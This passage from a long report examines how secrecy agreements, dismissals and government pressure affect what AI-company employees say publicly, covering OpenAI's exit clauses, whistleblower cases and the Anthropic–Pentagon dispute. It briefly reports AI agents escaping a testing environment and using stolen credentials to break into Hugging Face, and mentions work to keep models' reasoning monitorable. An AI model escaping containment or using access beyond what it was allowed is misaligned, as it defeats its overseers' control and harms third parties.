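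He did not yet know what he wanted to say. In the same thread he said that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company in future, and that media attention scared him a bit. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so his refusal preserved his right to give opinions and discuss public facts but did not let him describe what he had seen in unreleased models.

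He soon used that right, telling Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left the company (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that this remark harmed the company's reputation, which the clause forbade.

### The company's reversal

Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article and said he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Piper found Kwon's signature on a separation letter that set out the 60-day condition. She also found Altman's signature on incorporation documents from April 2023, which let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company".

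On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and to release former employees from it, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

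If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo did not lose his units, but he made his decision believing that he would. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* points out that a company can silence people with a threat it never carries out.

Some uncertainty remained. OpenAI still decided who could take part in share sales. It also sent out different versions of the release, telling some former employees that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement and others that it was releasing them from specific clauses. One recipient said the release covered criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, and so asked the personnel department for permission before mentioning either. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, doubted that an email had much legal force, because her agreement said that both parties had to sign any change.

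### Counting the people still bound

The LessWrong post was an attempt to find out which former OpenAI staff were still under the agreement. Its writers estimated that more than 500 might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported their release. Their list of former staff included people who by then held senior positions at the American and British AI safety institutes. The writers argued that nobody could trust an official to evaluate AI companies while that official was under a secret promise not to criticise one of them.

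Telecommunications companies cannot reveal that the government has secretly demanded customer data, so some publish a statement that they have received no such demand, known as a warrant canary, and take it down if one arrives. A public request to former OpenAI employees adapted this method. It asked those who were free to speak to say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative.

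The five reported releases are weak evidence of how many people were still bound. The 500 were people who might have signed, and the writers corrected the post after three of the officials and researchers it named said they had never signed. People who had been released also had reasons not to say so, including the secrecy clause and a wish to avoid the controversy. Piper, who had stayed in touch with many former employees, was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone who signed after 2019, and that people who had left earlier could get a release if they asked. She thought the main exceptions were mutual agreements, probably including those of the people who left to found Anthropic. If she was right, Anthropic's leaders may still have been bound by a promise not to criticise OpenAI.

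Barnes's account is useful because she signed the agreement and then spent her career evaluating AI companies. She wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She still felt restricted, but she thought confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power discouraged criticism more than the clause did. A company that dislikes a critic can be less willing to collaborate on research, or can make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. She also thought that many researchers stay quiet because they want people to see them as neutral experts, which ending the agreements would not change.

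### Anthropic's severance agreements

In the summer of 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He based this on private information that he would not share. A researcher who had left Anthropic in 2023 replied that the company had offered no such agreement.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then confirmed that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. The company had started removing them on 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's reversal. McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed could now say so and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

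He also stressed that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. This difference matters because someone who turns down severance pay still keeps everything they have earned. For the public the result is much the same, since a person who accepts the money goes quiet and nobody knows why.

McCandlish regretted that some old agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka replied that this was a lie, because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people from mentioning them. McCandlish later added that he was not denying that Anthropic had offered secret agreements. Without the text of an agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether "unclear" was a fair description.

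### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed it.

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, while five of the seven who had left gave their names. The only current employee of any company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Thirteen people are a tiny sample, but they all endorsed the same text on the same day, so differences in belief cannot explain who gave a name.

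The signers argued that they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, because the companies did not have to share much of what they knew about the dangers of their systems. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. Many of the risks that worried the signers, such as losing control of an AI system, were "not yet regulated", so an employee who reported them might have no protection. In 2024 an AI researcher who thought a model was too dangerous to release usually could not point to a broken rule, as a safety engineer at a chemical plant can.

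The signers asked the companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- They would set up an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns with the public as well, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
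- They would not retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had already promised most of what the first principle requires. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would judge for themselves whether the other channels had failed. The signers conceded that staff should use an anonymous channel first once an adequate one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then.

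### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that protects investors. Their 1 July letter asked SEC chair Gary Gensler to enforce the agency's rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) adds that the whistleblowers said the matter was urgent because of the risks of irresponsible AI deployment.

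SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to obstruct anyone who wants to report a possible breach of securities law to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies, so it can apply to AI developers that are not publicly traded. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up whistleblower rewards.

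Even a victory would have protected only some employees who spoke out, because the rule covers reports to the SEC about securities violations. It might cover an employee who told the agency that OpenAI had misled investors about its safety tests, but it would not cover one who told a newspaper that a model could help attack a power grid.

Politicians from both parties took up the issue. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked Altman for copies of the revised agreements and the number of times employees had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and his colleagues asked in a U.S. Senate letter whether OpenAI would confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024) describes a letter from two more Democrats,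 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, who asked whether the federal government needed to intervene.

In September 2024 the SEC fined seven other companies more than $3 million in total over clauses that broke the same rule. No outcome of the OpenAI complaint appears to be public. The agency often closes cases without announcing it, so the lack of news could mean that it found nothing, lost interest or is still investigating.

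### What departing staff sign now

No exit agreements from 2025 or 2026 seem to have leaked, so it is unclear what OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals now ask of people who leave. The best evidence is how former staff behave. Steven Adler, an OpenAI safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left and called the race to build highly capable AI a very risky gamble. He left after OpenAI said it would drop its non-disparagement clause, so his criticism suggests that the company did drop it, or at least that he did not sign one.

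That April, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a judge for permission to weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and several of them, including Adler and Kokotajlo, soon signed an open letter against its plan to restructure, as Fortune reported. Former employees were criticizing the company much more openly than in early 2024. But these are only the people who chose to speak, so their criticism can't show whether severance agreements kept others silent.

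OpenAI's reversal did not change confidentiality agreements, which are now probably the stronger restraint. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that the company called the reason a "breach of trust". The dispute was about sensitive information, not criticism.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A rival that learned how a laboratory trained its best model could copy in weeks what took a year to develop. Publishing how testers got past a model's safeguards would help criminals do the same before engineers could fix the problem. The signers of the Right to Warn letter accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

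Confidentiality can also make people more candid inside a company. An engineer may write "this result frightens me" in an internal message but choose milder words if a colleague might pass it to a journalist. Outside testers also need companies to trust them. Barnes wanted a reputation for keeping agreements she had signed, so that companies would share confidential information with her.

These reasons support secrecy about particular information, but people disagree about how far the contracts go beyond that. In the LessWrong thread about Kokotajlo, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that he had signed OpenAI confidentiality agreements about three times, once to give a talk at its office, and that they left him free to discuss anything he had learned elsewhere. Habryka replied that many people who are unsure what they have signed share almost nothing about the company, to be safe.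 Both can be right, since people confident enough to read a contract closely will speak more freely.

The case for non-disparagement agreements is much weaker, because confidentiality agreements already protect trade secrets and security. The best argument for them is that a company that fires someone for good reason may be unable to answer that person's complaints without revealing private details or inviting a lawsuit, so it pays for silence. A short clause about the dismissal would be enough. It would not need to last a lifetime, cover the company's approach to safety, or be secret.

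Even a well-drafted confidentiality agreement gives the company control over which facts about its models become public. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that AI laboratories alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. A company can publish its reassuring test results while staff who know about the worrying ones are not allowed to correct the impression. To reduce this problem, Barnes favoured an idea she credited to the researcher Paul Christiano. A company would mark its most important public promises, such as a pledge to pause development at a certain level of danger, and employees could anonymously attach public caveats to them.

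### Contracts under different governments

In the earlier calculation, a change of government raised or lowered the professor's expected penalty. A former employee with a non-disparagement agreement risks losing equity or being sued whether the government is friendly or hostile, because the contract does not expire when a president leaves office.

OpenAI's non-disparagement provision dated from 2019, during Trump's first term, and lasted through most of Biden's. When Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, his administration wanted to hear about the dangers that OpenAI's staff knew best, but those who left the company that winter were still signing promises never to criticise it.

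Non-disparagement agreements complicate any comparison of what AI experts said before and after January 2025. Hundreds of former OpenAI employees may have regained the right to criticise the company in May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office. If they spoke more in 2025 than in 2023, the new government may not be the reason. Their increased criticism could also hide a chilling effect on other experts who spoke less over the same period.

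Politics still affects how much force the contracts have, because government agencies decide whether to police them. The whistleblowers had appealed to Gensler, a Biden appointee who left in January 2025. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) describes "sweeping changes in leadership, priorities, and personnel" at the SEC during the following year. Its workforce shrank, and by early 2026 all three remaining commissioners came from the president's party. A lawyer advising an employee in 2026 would therefore have less reason to count on the agency's help, though none of this shows that the SEC dropped the complaint for political reasons.

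In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces workers' rights, ruled that employers could not offer most non-managerial staff severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. Its general counsel then issued guidance interpreting the ruling broadly. Trump dismissed her in January 2025, and her acting successor withdrew the guidance within weeks. The ruling still stood, but employers had less reason to fear that the board would enforce it.

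Newer statutes let AI company staff report some dangers regardless of any agreements they have signed, though these laws depend on officials being willing to enforce them. A former employee whose only protection is an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" an agreement is relying on the company not to change its position.

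## Dismissals, resignations and anonymous disclosures at AI companies

Employees learn how a company will respond if they speak by watching what happens to colleagues who have spoken, since a contract shows only what the company may do.

### Twenty-two cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which connects insiders at AI companies with lawyers, searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. It then focused on cases about AI safety or the frontier AI companies, and by March 2026 it had published 22. In six of these, the whistleblowers gave their names. The other sixteen are anonymous disclosures that insiders made through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026.

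The named cases run from 2018 to 2024.

| Person | Company | Concern | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China | Resigned after a month of asking managers to explain the project |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Executives blocked a paper on the risks of language models | Lost her job; Google called it a resignation |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Poor safety precautions and the Autopilot driving system | Won two legal cases and about £10,000, but is still unemployed |
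| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Harm that the company knew its products caused | Released internal documents and testified to legislators |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent and sexual pictures from an image generator | Still works at Microsoft |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Secrecy about the risks of advanced AI | Left without signing the exit agreement |

Three of the six have since founded organisations that try to hold AI companies to account. AIWI also found that every named case led to some change at the company. This is weak evidence that warnings work, because a warning that changed nothing is less likely to become known. AIWI worked from public sources and invited the whistleblowers to comment on their own stories, but it did not contact the companies, so the collection covers the employers' side less fully.

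Six of the anonymous cases come from OpenAI, five from xAI, and the rest from Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI may have had more problems than its rivals, more staff willing to talk, or more reporters asking questions. The counts alone are not enough to tell which of these explains the difference.

Anonymous insiders tended to disclose specific facts. In April 2025 they said OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. That August, reporters obtained a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with minors. After its publication, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. In September, more than 30 current and former xAI workers said users had gotten the company's chatbot, Grok, to produce child sexual abuse material.

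AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now "far outpacing" public disclosure. All the named cases on its list began before Trump returned to office, and all the anonymous ones came after. But AIWI collected anonymous cases only for those twelve months, so the pattern is not evidence that insiders began hiding their names because the government had changed. Anonymous insiders also leaked documents under Biden, including those used in Piper's articles on OpenAI's exit papers. Without a count for 2023 or 2024, nobody can say whether the number of anonymous cases rose.

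### Tracing leaks

One of the sixteen disclosures, from February 2026, was about identifying employees who leak information. According to AIWI's summary, OpenAI's security team built a custom version of ChatGPT that could search the company's Slack messages, email and documents. The team gave it news articles based on leaks, and it compared them with internal material to find out which employees had access to the leaked information.

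Investigators can narrow the search for a leaker by checking which employees opened every document containing the leaked facts. Suppose, hypothetically, that an article reveals three secret facts, each from a different document, at a company of 5,000 people. If 400 employees opened the first document, 150 the second and 60 the third, perhaps only eight opened all three. That leaves eight suspects, but at least seven may well be innocent, and all eight would be if the leaker heard the facts in a conversation.

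Employees who read widely will appear in more of these overlaps than employees who stay within one project. Safety researchers have to read widely because their work is to notice dangers in what other teams are building. They can protect themselves by opening fewer documents and writing less down, but that would make them worse at their job, even if they never considered contacting a journalist.

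AI companies have good reason to guard against theft. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. But the same search that finds a spy selling designs to a rival also finds an engineer who told a reporter about a skipped safety test.

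The public knows about the tracing tool only because somebody inside OpenAI described it anonymously, so it had not frightened everyone.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" for sexual conversations. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led OpenAI's product policy, opposed it. She was concerned about users' well-being and child safety, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed 'Adult Mode' for alleged discrimination* (2026). OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence.

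The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissal in February, and Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) summarises the story. OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and, according to TechSpot, that its decision was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Altman defended adult mode as a way of treating adult users like adults.

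The timing fits both accounts. A company that wanted to remove an opponent before a launch would act in these months, but a colleague can make a complaint at any time, including while the person accused is opposing a product. The complaint and any investigation notes would settle much of the question, but OpenAI has good reason to keep them private, since they concern both the man who complained and the woman he accused.

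Beiermeister's objection concerned the welfare of users, not hacking or loss of control. No public account suggests that anyone in Washington wanted her out. Her case matters for candor mainly because of what her colleagues may have concluded from it. An OpenAI employee with doubts about the next product had seen a vice president object and then leave under an accusation, and could not know whether her objection and departure were connected.

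### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity by leaving, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

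Coxon's most quoted claim was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleagues could confirm or deny this, since it was a claim about their own opinions. Evan Hubinger, who worked on alignment at Anthropic, replied publicly that they did believe it. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling systems smarter than the people who build them, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

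Hubinger and Marks said this under their own names while still working for the company, which employees in most industries would hesitate to do. But fear of AI does not mark anyone as disloyal at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to build a more careful company and whose chief executive often talks about the danger. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both called for a slowdown on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post. In Loury's terms, Anthropic's staff have natural cover on this subject. Hubinger took more of a risk with his remark about the missing plan, because it criticised his employer and not just the technology.

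Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the AP's questions about Coxon. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". That is a partial reply to him, though he would say the race continued anyway.

Some sceptics regard such warnings as advertising, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt. The fact that he had lost his equity in Anthropic supports his denial, since he could not gain from a rise in its share price. Colleagues who kept their shares while the company prepared to go public could not make the same argument.

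Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. In the Senate, the independent Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a select committee. The News International reported that the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune had joined the Democrat Amy Klobuchar behind a bill on safety testing. In the House, Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session. The Republican leadership showed little urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the November elections.

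A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The lawmaker would say so only anonymously, in order to speak candidly, which suggests that skeptics may also be reluctant to speak openly on such a heated subject.

Republican opposition was more open. *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 5 October Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing". Moreno criticized the head of the company, not the researcher who had resigned. A company about to sell shares has reason to care about a senator's public attack, whereas a senator can do little to an unemployed engineer.

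Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October on a package of AI bills. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that representatives of some of the biggest AI companies would also appear. CBS News later carried video of Coxon standing by his warning in testimony. He does not appear to have testified to the Senate.

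### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Coxon chose to leave. Three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had not, and the reasons are still in dispute.

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI let researchers from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. METR published a detailed report in late August.

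The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each described on X what the company had told them. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collect these accounts.

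| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | Helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She opened an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |
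| Mikita Balesni | Sought agreement between companies to keep models "monitorable" | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details first, and kept his managers informed |

A model is monitorable when people can follow its written reasoning well enough to catch it misbehaving. On 1 September the technology news site The Information had published a leak about a technique that might make OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor in this way. The three denied being the source and wrote that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, and said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

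OpenAI first said that the researchers had handled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader praised the three, agreed with their recommendations and denied any retaliation. It did not tell TechCrunch which policies they had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). METR declined to comment to NPR.

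The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. The researchers agree that Korbak communicated closely with METR, that Balesni shared material outside the company and that Wang opened an email not meant for her. The sides disagree about whether a rule forbade these things at the time. The letter concedes that internal policies on the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". That helps the researchers, since nobody can reliably follow a rule that does not exist yet, but it also means a manager could have sincerely believed that Korbak had gone too far.

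OpenAI could name the policies without revealing the information itself, and its refusal leaves colleagues to guess which policies it means. Korbak said the company gave him its reason only orally, without details of what he had said or when.

The three also wrote that the handling of the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before. They knew those colleagues well, but they had an interest in the claim, and employees who are afraid will not come forward to confirm it. OpenAI's memo is no better as evidence, because a manager wrote it.

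The claim is plausible even if OpenAI is telling the truth. Suppose a researcher used to put the risk of losing their job over frank conversations with METR at 2%. After the dismissals, they think it equally likely that the company was punishing candor, which would make the risk 20%, or real misconduct, which would leave it at 2%. Their estimate is now 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%, more than five times what it was. To lower it, OpenAI would have to convince them that a clear rule exists and that they are following it. The letter asked OpenAI to state plainly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

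### Reprisal or misconduct

Journalists write about a dismissal when the person had criticised the company, and this alone can make an innocent company look guilty of retaliation. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, 300 of whom have complained about safety, and each year it dismisses 2% of its staff for misconduct, regardless of their opinions. On average, it would dismiss six critics and 54 other employees a year. If reporters cover only the six, readers will think the company gets rid of critics.

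If the company did punish critics and dismissed 4% of them, readers would see twelve stories instead of six. They still could not tell whether it was punishing critics unless they knew how many critics there were and how often other employees lost their jobs. OpenAI has the personnel records needed to answer the question, while outsiders have only a few cases, chosen because they look suspicious.

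A company can also punish someone for a real offence that it would have forgiven in anybody else. Most people who handle confidential information for years break some rule, and an investigator who searches one person's messages closely enough will usually find it. The useful evidence is therefore how the company treated others who did the same thing. Wang has a strong case if OpenAI has kept other employees who opened a misdirected email and reported it, and a weak one if it has dismissed them.

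A lawsuit can force a company to produce such evidence. A former xAI engineer sued the company in a California state court in 2026, claiming that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in Grok (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). His claim is no better proven than Wang's or Beiermeister's, but a judge may eventually see documents from both sides. Settlements often end that possibility because the parties agree to keep quiet. Krupski is unusual among the six named whistleblowers because his court victories against Tesla support his account.

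### The people nobody counts

Nobody collects cases of employees who noticed something alarming and said nothing. The closest thing to a count is the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which called in July 2026 for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work could catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed it, including 394 from OpenAI. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid, or never read it.

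The petition also makes it less clear that Coxon broke a silence. Publicity after one resignation could well encourage others, as Kuran's theory predicts when people are waiting for somebody else to go first. Hubinger and Marks replied to Coxon almost at once, Altman and Amodei spoke four days later, and in early October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned with an essay in The Atlantic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) described a "growing chorus" of worried employees.

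But the July attack on Hugging Face could have produced the same sequence without Coxon. The attack prompted the petition two months before he resigned, and NPR reports that it contributed to his decision. Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue in tests. When several people react to one event, their statements cluster in time whether or not they influence each other. Coxon clearly did enlarge the audience, since employees who resigned in protest could expect some articles in the technology press before September and could hope for the attention of Congress afterwards.

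The October dismissals discouraged speaking out. In the professor's calculation, Coxon's reception raised the value of speaking, while OpenAI's treatment of Korbak, Wang and Balesni raised the likely penalty. Because that penalty applies mainly to people who want to keep their jobs, the two events together make resigning to warn the public more attractive than staying to argue, although only those who stay see the next model.

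Named and anonymous insiders also told the public different things. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks described beliefs and general dangers, which a confidentiality agreement does not cover. The anonymous sources described shortened tests, an internal policy document and a leak-tracing tool. Most people will find the named warnings easier to believe, but a regulator can do more with the details from anonymous sources.

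### Fear of the employer and fear of the government

If employees of AI companies mainly feared the government, disputes like these should have become more common, or at least changed in character, after January 2025. The older cases make such a change hard to see. Poulson and Gebru left Google during Trump's first term. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, under Biden. He said that he had shown outside researchers a document after removing sensitive details, and that the company had held against him a memo to its board about security. His dispute closely resembles Balesni's, which came two and a half years later, under Trump.

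In August 2024, while Biden was still president, Kokotajlo told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" inside OpenAI on people who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff on decisions about what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

The mention of lobbyists suggests why employees may not be freer to speak under a government that takes their warnings seriously. Such a government may respond with rules that cost the company money, which gives managers more reason to stop the warnings. When officials dismiss warnings, a researcher's paper is less likely to lead to regulation, but it may annoy an administration that the company wants to please. An employer can therefore have a reason to keep employees quiet under either government, and employees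 may notice little change when one replaces the other.

The October dismissals became public in the same week that OpenAI signed the White House accord, which provides for outside evaluators. Those dismissed included the company's technical contact with one such evaluator. Pressure from Washington to keep quiet is therefore an unlikely reason for the dismissals.

Fear of the government is easier to find in one of the anonymous cases. In January 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract, and a senior defence official warned that the company might become a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's engineers expressed concern internally. An engineer who spoke publicly about the dispute would have had to worry about breaking confidentiality and worsening the company's relations with its most powerful customer. Hubinger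 was protected when he called AI dangerous because Anthropic's management agrees, but that would not have protected him if he had discussed the company's negotiations with the Pentagon, since doing so could have harmed the negotiations.

For some employees, fear of the employer and fear of the government are hard to separate. A researcher working in the United States on an H-1B, a visa for skilled foreign workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing the job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. The employer decides on the dismissal, and the government decides its immigration consequences. Such a researcher may avoid criticizing either, and would find it hard to say in a survey which one they feared, because losing the job could also mean losing the right to stay.

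## Reprisals against companies and advocacy groups

Trump's 2025 order against Chris Krebs also penalised his employer, SentinelOne. In February 2026 the Trump administration took much harsher measures against Anthropic, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether those measures were a reprisal for what the company had said.

### The two refused uses

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the largely undisputed facts of the dispute. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top secret work. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

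In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. The first point is an expert's judgement about his own product, which is what a buyer of weapons technology most needs to hear. The second is closer to a political opinion. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

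Both sides were arguing in public by then. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a memorandum in January that dismissed "utopian idealism" about AI, and Amodei published a long essay and gave an interview to the New York Times. When they met on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. Those vendors may have trusted their models more, or they may have seen no benefit in raising doubts with a customer who did not want to hear them.

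Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

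### The posts and the paperwork

Trump replied at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. On his social media platform he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and said he was directing his department to apply the label. He also forbade any firm that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Trump's ban was so broad that the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, according to Lin's March ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.

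Michael gave the formal justification afterwards in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the label the next day. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and wrote that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

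That same day a news site published a memo that Amodei had written to his staff on 27 February, after OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and wrote that the government disliked Anthropic partly because it supported AI regulation. He soon apologised for the memo's tone, and the government later cited it in court. Executives who saw the memo leaked and then cited in court have a reason to be less frank even with their own employees.

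The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies had already begun cutting ties, and more than 100 corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had an interest in a high estimate, but even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its two-year contract with the Pentagon.

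### The test for retaliation

Anthropic sued on 9 March. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people or companies for protected speech, and lawyers call such a reprisal "retaliation". Lin applied the test that federal courts in the western states use, which requires a claimant to prove three things:

- The claimant said or did something that the Constitution protects.
- The government's response would discourage a person of "ordinary firmness" from continuing.
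- The protected speech was a substantial motive for that response.

A claimant who proves all three can still lose if the government shows that it would have done the same thing anyway. For example, a city inspector might close a restaurant a week after its owner criticises the mayor. If the kitchen was so dirty that the inspector would have closed the restaurant without the criticism, the owner loses, even if the mayor welcomed the closure.

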